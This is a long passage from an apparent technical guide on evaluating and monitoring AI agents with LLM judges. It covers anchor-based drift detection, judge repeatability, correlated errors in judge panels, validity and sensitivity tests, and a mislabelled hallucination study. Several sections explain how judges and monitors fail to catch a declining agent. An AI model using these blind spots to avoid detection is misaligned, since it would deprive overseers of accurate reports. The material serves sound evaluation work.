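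A change in the judge, however, affects both monitors. A harsher judge gives lower scores to live outputs as well as to anchors, so the main monitor can raise an alarm about an agent that hasn't changed. The rule makes the wrong call when that alarm comes too far ahead of the anchor alarm:

chance of blaming the agent for a judge change = P(T_main + W < T_anchor)

T_main and T_anchor are the times of the two alarms. A more sensitive main monitor makes this mistake more likely unless the team also strengthens the anchor monitor, either by re-scoring anchors more often or by using more of them. The team can also widen the guard window, though the main drawback is a later verdict.

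### What Li tested

Li took 1,498 items from each of two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 and TL;DR. The HelpSteer2 items are AI assistants' responses rated on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the TL;DR items are summaries rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. Li ran 60 streams with different random seeds for each of four conditions: no change, a worse agent, a changed judge, and both changes together. The main setup had 200 anchors.

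For one judge change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average score on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Li calls this a silent version change, although it also swaps a Pro model for a Flash model. For the other, Li kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, which included the instruction "when torn, choose the lower". This lowered the averages by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of HelpSteer2's five criteria, and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

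The anchor monitor flagged the version change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, with median delays of 498 and 555 items. Two of the 60 HelpSteer2 alarms seem to have come before the change, since Li's comparison of detectors gives a detection rate of 97%. The rule never attributed the version change to the agent, but this was an easy case because the main monitor detects only falls in scores and the new judge mostly gave higher ones.

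The stricter prompt is the better test, since it can set off both alarms. For each dataset, the table shows how often the verdict was "judge" in the 120 runs where the prompt changed.

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

In the remaining runs, the rule blamed the agent. The results were better on TL;DR because the stricter prompt moved the scores further there, and the anchor alarm came after a median of 205 items instead of 370. (Li's text gives the last result as 240 of 240, but the table in the paper covers 120 runs.)

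In half of these runs, the agent had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict, because the main alarm can't be trusted once the judge has changed. With the widest window on HelpSteer2, the agent had also got worse in 53 of the 110 runs with correct verdicts. A team that only repaired the judge would have missed a real decline in all 53, so after a repair a team also has to check the agent again.

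When only the agent got worse, the rule returned "agent" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It wrongly returned "judge" in two runs on each dataset and did not detect the decline in the rest.

### Too few anchors

The method became unreliable when Li used 50 anchors and re-scored one every twenty items, which gave 45 anchor scores over the 900 items after the change instead of 180. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and left the agent unchanged. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the agent in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With the full anchor set, it did so in no runs on HelpSteer2 and five on TL;DR. With the small set, the method also detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

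Too few anchors may be worse than none, because the team here would get a definite answer that is usually wrong. Without anchors, it would at least know that it can't tell a worse agent from a changed judge.

Even the full set of anchors can be too weak for a sensitive main monitor. When Li raised the main judge's share of live items from 10% to 30%, the share of judge changes wrongly attributed to the agent rose from 7% to 33%. The test used HelpSteer2 with the stricter prompt, a window of 50 items and 30 runs per setting.

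### Other detectors on the same anchors

Li also applied two older detectors to the same anchor scores. The rolling z-test's false-alarm rate was 75% on HelpSteer2, the figure given in the last section, and 67% on TL;DR. In the streams with a changed judge, 16 of 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR came before the change. The test looks fast on a chart of detection delays partly because it raises alarms so easily.

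Li set the threshold for the Page–Hinkley test using 60 other streams without a change. This kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but the test found the version change in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively. The e-process raised false alarms on two of 60 unchanged streams (3%) in each dataset, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 12%.

### Cost, and how far the results carry over

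The main setup costs about 64% as much as having the main judge score every item. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points, the live sample for 30 and the anchors for 20. Li also describes a version that costs 21% as much but misses most declines in the agent's performance.

The shop's judge scores only one run in ten, so copying this setup would save nothing. The shop could keep the same ratio of two anchor scores to three live ones, which would mean about 133 anchor scores a day alongside its 200 live scores. In the HelpSteer2 runs, the version change took about 100 anchor scores to detect, so the shop could expect an alarm within a day of a similar change.

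That estimate assumes the results apply to agents. The study is a single-author preprint, and its items are responses and summaries, not agent traces. The shop's anchors would have to be stored traces, including tool results. A judge that looks up payments in a live database couldn't re-score them fairly, because the records may have changed since.

The 60 runs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they draw different samples from the same stored scores. "60 of 60" therefore describes only one judge change on one dataset. Because the scores were stored, an unchanged judge also gave each anchor exactly the same score every time. A real judge may vary from call to call, so the baseline would contain some error, and an e-process that runs long enough could eventually report that error as judge drift. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the error.

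Some changes are hard to detect with any modest set of anchors. Li combines the anchors from all topics, so if few of them mention gift cards, a change that made the judge stricter only about gift cards might go unnoticed. The anchors also can't show how the judge handles outputs unlike them. If an update makes the agent's bad answers more plausible, as in the earlier example, the score can rise even though the agent has got worse, and neither monitor would raise an alarm.

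### When the human standard moves

Anchors show whether the judge still scores as it used to, which is useful only while the old labels are right. If the shop shortens its refund period and updates the rubric to match, the judge will fail anchors in which the agent refunded a 45-day-old order, even though people labelled those runs as passes. This sets off the anchor alarm. The judge has changed, but changing it back would be a mistake. If the shop forgets to update the rubric, the judge will keep marking down correct refusals without setting off the alarm.

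Fresh human labels can expose an outdated rubric. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks the judges that assess its short explanations of why it recommends a title. Each week, at least three people label each of about 300 explanations, and the majority verdict becomes the reference label. The sample includes explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, and is weighted toward newer titles.

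Netflix scores the judge and each rater against the majority verdict, for example on the share of bad explanations they reject. An alert goes off if

judge's score < raters' mean − 2 × raters' standard deviation

If three raters score 94%, 90% and 86%, their mean is 90% and their standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge needs at least 82%. In a harder week, they might score 90%, 80% and 70%, and the judge would need only 60%. The lower threshold avoids penalising the judge for cases that people also find hard. But a standard deviation from three people is a very rough estimate, and the judge could get much worse without triggering an alert in the weeks when people disagree most.

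No alert went off during the five-week trial, so the study doesn't show how well the rule detects a real change. Reading the explanations every week uncovered problems that didn't show up in the agreement scores. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. When a problem recurred, Netflix's experts revised the guidelines that both the raters and the judges follow, and retuned the judges to match.

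### Frozen labels or fresh ones

A fall in weekly agreement has several possible causes, including a changed judge, harder titles and stricter raters. Frozen anchors isolate the effect of a changed judge, but over time they stop representing current requests and the current standard. Li recommends refreshing them periodically but leaves open how to do it.

Each refresh also sets a new baseline, which can hide gradual change in the judge just as a moving baseline hides a slow decline in the agent. The team can avoid this by replacing only the anchors that are out of date. At each refresh, people relabel the old anchors without seeing the earlier labels. If the labels still match but the judge's scores have changed, the judge has changed. If the labels have changed, the standard has probably changed, or the new raters are stricter. At the shop, perhaps 30 of 200 anchors would concern orders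 between 30 and 60 days old. The shop could replace those and keep comparing the judge with its original baseline on the other 170.

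## Whether the judge scores consistently

Anchors show whether a judge's scores have shifted over time. But even an unchanged judge can give the same trace two different scores. *Judge repeatability* is how consistently a judge gives the same score to the same output. The literature often calls this the judge's reliability, which is easy to confuse with the agent's reliability.

### Four reasons for a different verdict

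The most obvious reason a judge's verdicts vary is that the model picks its words partly by chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated every comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict. The verdict never changed on about a third of the questions, but on 28% of them, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan suspects that the remaining variation comes from the supplier's servers, which can round numbers differently from call to call. The answers in each pair were good and closely matched, so these judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary traffic.

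Judges also give the same response different grades. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges graded each response ten times, and at least 20% of the grades differed from the most common grade for that response.

The wording of the instruction also affects the scores. When Yagubyan rewrote it without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes only 1.2% of the variance in scores to the prompting strategy alone, but 5.6% to the combination of strategy and judge. A prompt that makes one judge stricter may therefore have little effect on another, so a team that switches judges has to test its prompt again.

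*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had judges compare AI systems' answers in both orders, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The shop's judge grades one trace at a time, so it can't favor whichever answer comes first, but the order of the lines in its rubric could have a similar effect.

Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Yagubyan's two judge models agreed on the majority verdict for only 22 of the 29 questions. Part of the disagreement between judges arises because some score consistently higher or lower than others. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), these offsets accounted for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores under the default setup.

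### Which errors a trend can survive

An offset that large would ruin an absolute score, yet it may do no harm to a trend. For a judge that gives grades, each score is roughly

score = quality + constant offset + random error + error linked to the output's features

Subtracting one week's average from the next gives

change in score = change in quality + change in linked error + leftover noise

The offset cancels when one week's score is subtracted from the other's, so if the judge is half a point too harsh in both weeks, the difference is still right. With passes and fails, constant error rates don't cancel completely, but they only make a fall look smaller, as in the earlier example.

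Random errors average out if they are independent between runs. In Yagubyan's study, repeated grades of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale. That makes a single grade of 8 hard to tell from a 9, but over 200 runs the standard error of the average is 0.6/√200, or about 0.04 points. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images and text, the judge scored identical outputs three times, and most models' average scores barely changed.

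Judge error is dangerous when it is linked to a feature of the replies, such as length, because it can hide a drop in quality. If a judge favours long replies, an update that makes replies longer could lower true quality by 0.2 points but add 0.3 points for length, so the measured score would rise by 0.1. Scoring ten times as many runs would make that score more precise but would not remove the bias.

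Anand estimated how large this kind of error can be by having nine judges score 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). Some judges favoured particular systems more than their general leniency would explain. As a result, a single judge couldn't detect differences between two systems smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the benchmark, however many items it scored. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, and the problem was smaller when only the six current models were used as judges. Two versions of one agent are probably also more alike than two of Anand's systems. However, Anand's method measures disagreement between judges, so it can't detect a preference that they all share.

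This error almost disappeared when the judges instead compared two systems' answers directly, in both orders. For a new release, the shop could have the judge compare the old and new agents' replies on its fixed test set the same way.

To track a trend, it is usually better to score new runs than to score the same runs repeatedly. Suppose the agent's true pass rate is 90%, the judge passes 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and its errors are random, so a second call may correct them. Scoring 200 runs once gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Scoring each of them five times reduces it to 1.6, but using the same 1,000 calls to score 1,000 different runs reduces it to 1.0.

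Repeating the judgment makes more sense when a single verdict decides something, such as whether to hold a refund. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat majority 95% of the time, and more than 50 repeats on the least stable half of the questions. The vote gives the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore reports a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with human ratings.

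### A coefficient that describes the answers

Some researchers summarise a judge's consistency with a coefficient from educational testing. One of these, KR-20, applies to tests in which every answer is right or wrong, and shows how far the questions agree on which students are good. For a judge with a checklist, the outputs replace the students and the checklist lines replace the questions:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

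K is the number of lines, pⱼ is the share of outputs that satisfy line j according to the judge, and s² is the variance of the outputs' total scores. None of these terms separates out the judge's effect on the scores. The coefficient is high when outputs that satisfy one line tend to satisfy the others too, which increases the variance of the totals.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each of which had a checklist of ten statements. Every answer contained a known subset of the statements, so the correct verdicts were known without human labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then judged yes or no whether each answer contained each statement on its checklist. It returned ten readable verdicts for 180 of the 210 answers.

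KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. The second figure is easy to reproduce, and the calculation doesn't involve Claude. The correct totals averaged 5.51 out of ten, with a standard deviation of 2.16. If every line is present in 55.1% of answers, the sum in the formula is 2.47 and s² is 4.67, so KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52.

The near-perfect match was partly luck. If the judge had made errors independently at its measured rates, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47, but the errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised it again. A judge can therefore make more errors without lowering KR-20.

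In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only the answers. When every answer had the same expected number of correct statements, the reliability coefficient KR-20 averaged 0.01. When the expected share of correct statements ranged from 10% to 90%, it averaged 0.68. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% got almost the same coefficient, 0.451 and 0.457, because the second judge scored more varied answers.

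The same caution applies to Yagubyan's finding that noise accounts for 44.7% of the variance in grades, because nearly all the answers were good, with averages above 9 out of 10. If their true grades had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have made up about 8% of the variance. The 0.6-point standard deviation of repeated grades is more useful, because it doesn't change merely because other answers are more varied.

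Zhu suggests that teams with reference labels also compute the coefficient on those labels as a check. If an error-free scorer would get about the same value, the coefficient provides little information about the judge.

### Two error rates

In Zhu's test, the judge accepted 10.4% (95% interval 5.5% to 15.5%) of the statements missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% (95% interval 0.0% to 0.3%) of those present.

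Unlike KR-20, these rates show which way the judge errs. This judge is lenient, so an agent that starts leaving out required steps will get credit for about a tenth of the steps it omits. The correction for a judge's errors can use these rates directly, with *a* at 99.9% and *b* at 10.4%. A 10-point fall in the share of satisfied lines would appear in the judge's scores as a fall of about 9 points.

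The overall error rate of 4.72% is less informative because it depends on the mix of verdicts. The same judge would be wrong on 1.1% of all lines if nine in ten were satisfied, and on 9.4% if one in ten were.

Measuring the judge's error rate on each checklist line can help a team repair its rubric. Five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. The judge was also wrong on 14.4% of the lines that came first in their checklist, but this may be due to their content rather than their position, since they were different statements from the other lines.

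The 30 answers without readable verdicts could matter more than any of this. If every missing verdict counts as an error, the error rate rises from 4.72% to 18.3%. Anand had a related problem, with some judges returning empty replies because their length limit was too low. The shop's chart might count a missing verdict as a failure or leave it out of the average. Either way, a rise in missing verdicts could change the score, so the shop should plot their number separately.

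The error rates may not carry over to other judges or tasks. Zhu tested only one model, and the readable verdicts cover only 13 questions. The answers also repeated the checklist statements word for word, which made the task easier than checking a refund trace.

### Item response theory and the 0.7 cut-off

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a more elaborate method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates students' abilities while allowing for differences between the questions. In this adaptation, the "questions" are four wordings of the judge's instruction: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some synonyms. Each output has a hidden quality θ, and the chance that it gets a score of at least k is

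P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

βₖ is the quality at which this chance reaches one half, and α is how sharply the score responds to quality. Each wording has its own α and β, but all four share the same θ for an output. If the synonyms make the judge stricter, the β values for that wording go up while the estimated quality stays the same.

Choi and colleagues derive two measures from the model. The first measures how much the wordings differ in how tightly they group outputs of similar quality under the same score. The second is marginal reliability:

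ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

At ρ = 0.7, 70% of the variance in scores reflects differences between outputs and 30% is measurement error. Choi and colleagues set the minimum at 0.7, following conventions in psychological testing, and say a low value suggests that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

Zhu objects that ρ also depends on how much the outputs differ. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.3 and the variance of quality is 0.7, so ρ is 0.7. On a set of outputs with half that variance, ρ would be 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, and the judge would fail the test even though it was just as precise.

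The results in Choi and colleagues' own paper support the objection. They tested seven judges at a temperature of zero. On the yes-or-no question of whether a chat reply was understandable, ρ was between 0.34 and 0.53 for every judge. It is hard to believe that all seven lack the ability to judge this, since most exceeded 0.7 on several other criteria. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a reply sounded, ρ was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. A high ρ does not guarantee agreement with human ratings either, since in tests with images ρ was at least 0.80 for every judge, but their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings.

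The method is still useful for comparing judges on the same outputs and scale, or for choosing the scale. Its wording test covers only small edits to the instruction, and Choi and colleagues regard a full rewrite as a new instrument that needs its own test. By that standard, the shop starts a new score series whenever it rewrites its rubric, unless it also rescores some old traces with the new rubric.

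### An audit of eight judges

A team that wants a more consistent judge may try a larger or newer model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested both options in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They used four datasets with reference verdicts, three of which consist of comparisons between two answers.

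The largest gain came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the 4-billion-parameter one. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. The same step helped on Chatbot Arena. No other step between neighbouring models made a statistically significant difference after correction for the 18 tests. On the PandaLM dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was right 76.9% of the time and the smallest 77.9%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the comparison datasets.

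Replacing the judge in the middle of a score series can change the pass rate even if the new judge is about as accurate as the old one. Suppose the old judge wrongly fails 30 out of 1,000 outputs. The new one correctly passes those 30 but wrongly passes 30 others that the old one failed. Both are 97% accurate, yet the pass rate rises by 6 percentage points on the day of the switch.

The stronger judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax releases.

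Yang and colleagues also tried taking the majority of repeated verdicts from one model. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The extra verdicts added so little because the model tended to repeat its errors. The correlation between errors in repeated verdicts was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

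### How many opinions a panel contains

The value of a panel depends on how often its members are wrong about the same outputs. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, the panel is worth about

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% expected if the errors had been independent. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. More complex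 ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors.

The errors of more recent models aren't more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models averaged about 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, the majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, less than the judges' average of 71%.

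Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but its vote was right on 91.5% of items in the first dataset, slightly less often than the three leading models' vote. On the safety dataset, it was right on 71.3%, the best result of any panel. Adding judges whose errors are more independent helps only if those judges are also accurate enough.

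A panel can still outperform a single judge. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt carried only as much information as 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every single judge. Error correlations were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family added more than another prompt for the same model. In a score series, a panel also reduces the effect of one supplier updating its model. If one of five judges shifts, the average moves by only a fifth as much, though averaging does not protect against a preference that all five share.

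### What to measure before trusting the chart

The shop can test its judge on a few hundred stored traces that have reference labels. The traces should come from at least two versions of the agent, one known to be worse than another.

A consistency check can start by scoring each trace five times with the instruction unchanged. The spread of the scores shows how reliable a single score is, but only if the model generates a new reply each time. In Anand's study, the software between the researchers and the models initially returned a stored copy of the first reply for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Comparing the response identifiers revealed the fault. The repeats also show how stable the judge's agreement with people is. *Rating Roulette* (2025) asks what an agreement of 0.8 with human judges means when a model has low agreement with itself, since another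 run could produce a different figure.

Repeated scoring with one instruction can't show how its wording affects the scores, so the shop should also score the traces with several rewrites of the instruction. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. In Zhu's simulation of a judge that never varied under a fixed wording, studies with three wordings estimated the variance due to wording at 0.18 on average, with a standard deviation just as large. For a trend, the important comparison is between the two versions of the agent. If one wording gives pass rates of 90% and 84%, and another gives 86% and 80%, the levels differ but the fall is the same. If a third wording shows a rise, the direction of the trend depends on the wording.

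The last measurement, taken for each version of the agent, is the share of bad traces the judge passes (the false-accept rate) and the share of good traces it fails. With 100 bad traces, a false-accept rate of 10% has a confidence interval of about 6 percentage points either way. Errors in the labels can distort the rate further. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that rates estimated from imperfect labels measure the judge's agreement with the human reviewer rather than its accuracy.

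The distortion can be large when most traces are good. Suppose 90% are good, reviewers mislabel 5% of the good traces and 5% of the bad ones, and the judge makes no mistakes. Of every 1,000 traces, the reviewers label 140 as bad, but 45 of those are actually good. The judge correctly passes all 45, so its false-accept rate appears to be 32%. If a trace counts as bad only when two reviewers independently label it bad, the apparent rate drops to about 2%. However, this rule leaves out the traces that reviewers disagree about, and a real judge may make most of its mistakes on those.

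## Whether the judge measures the right thing

A judge can give the same verdict every time, agree with human reviewers on most traces, and still miss the property it is meant to measure. *Construct validity* is how well a score reflects that property. Random error reduces repeatability by making verdicts on the same trace differ, while systematic error reduces validity and remains however often the judge repeats its verdict. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow this distinction from the social sciences and argue that research on judges has concentrated on repeatability.

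### A judge that passes everything

Suppose the shop's judge passes every trace. Its repeatability is perfect, and if 90% of runs are good, it agrees with reviewers 90% of the time. The judge from the earlier examples, which passes 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, agrees with reviewers 92.5% of the time, so the two look about equally good. But if the agent's true pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, its score from the earlier judge falls by 6.5 points, while its score from the judge that passes everything stays at 100%.

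A statistic that corrects for chance agreement would expose this judge by scoring it zero. But it would not detect a judge that passes replies for being polite if the polite replies among the labelled traces were also the correct ones. That judge would start passing incorrect replies once an update made the agent polite in every case.

Agreement with people is therefore only one kind of evidence for validity. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach list seven kinds, which Chehbouni and colleagues use. The table shows how each kind applies to a judge that assesses compliance with a refund policy.

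| Kind of validity | Question for the shop |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Does the rubric cover every part of the policy? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with human reviewers? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores also respond to something else, such as politeness? |
| Predictive | Do low scores go with complaints or wrong payments? |
| Hypothesis | Does a version that the team knows is worse get a lower score? |
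| Consequential | What happens when the shop acts on the scores? |

### Two conditions for a valid judge

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test judges with pairs of nearly identical texts. A valid judge has to meet two conditions. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, and it must change when an edit changes the construct. The paper measures each condition as a share:

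invariance S = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

Suppose a trace shows that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded $60. A judge that scores policy compliance should change its verdict if the identity check is removed, because that breaks the policy, but not if the reply is made more formal. Which edits are relevant depends on the construct, since a judge that scores friendliness should change its verdict when the reply becomes more formal. Relevance doesn't depend on the size of the edit, since changing $60 to $600 adds only one character but can change whether the refund complies.

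Studies of whether judges favour long answers, or whichever answer comes first, measure only invariance. A judge that passes everything would get a perfect score in all of them, with S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have S = 0 and R = 1. For both judges, the average of S and R is 0.5, the same as for a judge that tosses a coin.

A weighted average doesn't solve the problem. With 80% of the weight on invariance, the judge that passes everything gets 0.80, while a judge with an invariance of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.35 gets 0.79. Multiplying the two numbers would at least give both useless judges zero. But a judge with an invariance of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.32 would get the same result as one with those scores swapped, so the shop couldn't tell from the product whether its judge misses real faults or reacts to irrelevant wording.

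If a judge gives grades, moving the pass mark can raise its sensitivity but lower its invariance. Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges at pass marks that give each an invariance of at least 0.90.

### Seven judges and overstated claims

The construct in their experiment was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim more certain, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves". The irrelevant edits changed the format, formality or clause order.

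Models from separate families wrote the edits, checked them and acted as judges. Three people then read each pair without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether one claimed more than the evidence supported. Without this human check, the experiment would have tested only whether models agree with one another. After it, 342 of the 478 pairs remained. Two further types of irrelevant edit, which made sentences longer, were excluded because the three people disagreed too often about whether the claim had changed.

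Across the seven judges, the verdict changed after an average of 5.5% of the edits that should have made no difference (invariance 0.945) and only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it (sensitivity 0.319).

Repeatability was a poor guide to sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561, although it gave a sentence the same grade on a second try only 41% of the time. Llama 4 Scout repeated 97% of its grades but had a sensitivity of 0.093.

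For all seven judges, widening a claim's scope changed the verdict more often than making the claim more certain. On average, strengthening a word such as "some" to "all" changed 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge changed 21.0%. At the shop, removing a hedge would turn "your refund should arrive within five days" into "your refund will arrive within five days". If the judge doesn't detect that difference, the agent can start making promises that the shop can't keep, and its score won't change.

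The figure of 0.319 may not apply to the shop's judge. The experiment used single scientific sentences, not agents' traces. A missing identity check may be easier to notice than a missing "may", but it could also be one missing line among hundreds. Most of the seven judges were small or low-cost models, so the leading models could do better. Chen and colleagues say the study covers four domains but don't name them or give results for each. A judge may also have lowered its grade without crossing the pass mark, a change that would show in average grades but not in the verdicts.

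### What low sensitivity does to the chart

Suppose an update makes the agent break the refund policy on an extra 10% of runs, and the judge flags 31.9% of those violations. The measured pass rate then falls by 3.2 points. At the same rate of false alarms, the shop would need about ten times as many scored runs to detect this fall as to detect one of 10 points. Correcting for the judge's error rates would bring the estimated fall back to about 10 points, but it would also widen the interval around the estimate by the same factor of about three.

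A very large decline would still be obvious. If violations rose by 50 percentage points, the score would fall by 16, far more than a normal day's variation. Low sensitivity mainly hides moderate declines and declines that consist of a fault the judge rarely detects.

The anchor set can't reveal faults that the judge consistently misses, because it only detects changes in the judge's scoring. To test for such faults, the shop can take 100 stored traces that comply with the policy and make one edit to a copy of each, such as deleting the identity check or raising the refund above the limit. It can make irrelevant edits to other copies and ask reviewers to confirm which edits matter. The edited traces have to remain coherent, because a later message that mentions the deleted check would give the judge an extra clue. The shop should also calculate sensitivity for each type of fault, because an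 average of 0.6 could mean that the judge detects nearly all the excessive refunds and hardly any of the missing identity checks.

### Labels that length can predict

Agreement with human labels can also make a judge look better than it is when irrelevant features predict the labels. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs that predicted which of two answers was preferred in a public set of labels, using only surface features such as an answer's length, punctuation and short sequences of characters.

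The programs were right on 55% to 67% of the pairs in the four public sets that contain them, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure came from MT-Bench, a collection of human votes on chatbots' answers. A judge that matched 70% of those votes would be less than 3 points better than a program that doesn't understand the answers.

Attempts to remove a bias toward long answers can create a bias toward short ones. RewardBench, another of the sets, was designed to give long answers no advantage, but according to Chen and colleagues, always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs.

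These results don't prove that judges rely on length. The programs learned from the labels, which a judge usually doesn't do. When the researchers trained a program on one set and tested it on another, which they could do for only two combinations, it did much worse. Voters may also have a good reason to prefer longer answers, such as the extra information in them.

The problem would be worse if the shop labelled every trace from an old version of its agent as bad and every trace from the new version as good. If the new version wrote shorter replies, a judge could match the labels by favouring short replies. In a set where the labels followed directly from how the answers were generated, the surface programs matched the labels 99.6% of the time. The shop therefore needs people to label each trace by reading it, without knowing which version produced it.

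### When reporting an error counts as making one

Even a capable judge measures the wrong thing if it is told to answer the wrong question. This happened in an earlier study by Rodrigues, which he re-examines in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026).

A planner agent, a booking agent and a travel advisor agent planned a trip together. The experimenters gave the booking agent the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent received everything the others wrote. A judge compared eight of the outputs from each trial with six facts about the trip and was instructed to flag any statement incompatible with them.

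The study was supposed to measure *hallucination*, meaning that an agent presents something false as true. But suppose the planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but that the task specifies Barcelona. The judge flags Lisbon as contradicting the facts, even though the planner has caught its teammate's mistake.

Rodrigues had three judges from different companies relabel the saved outputs. For each fact, the judges had to distinguish a false value that the agent asserted from one that it only attributed to another source. The table shows the average share of facts in each category for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

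| What the judge counted | No messages | All messages shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions, original judge | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 points |
| False values, asserted or reported | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 points |
| False values only reported | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 points |
| False values asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 points |

The 95% interval for the change in asserted errors ran from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 0.4. With all messages shared, the planner and the advisor produced 50 of the scored outputs. By majority vote, the judges found that 49 of these reported the wrong destination as someone else's claim and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew his earlier conclusion that sharing messages had spread the error.

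The new judges also found a large increase when they counted every mention of a false value, so a better model would not have fixed the original score. Comparing two conditions would remove the error only if it were the same in both, but the share of reported errors more than doubled when the agents could read each other's messages.

The same thing could happen on the shop's chart. Suppose the shop gives its refund agent access to notes from a second agent that checks for fraud. The refund agent starts pointing out mistakes in those notes, and the judge marks it down for doing so, so an agent that kept quiet about the mistakes would score higher.

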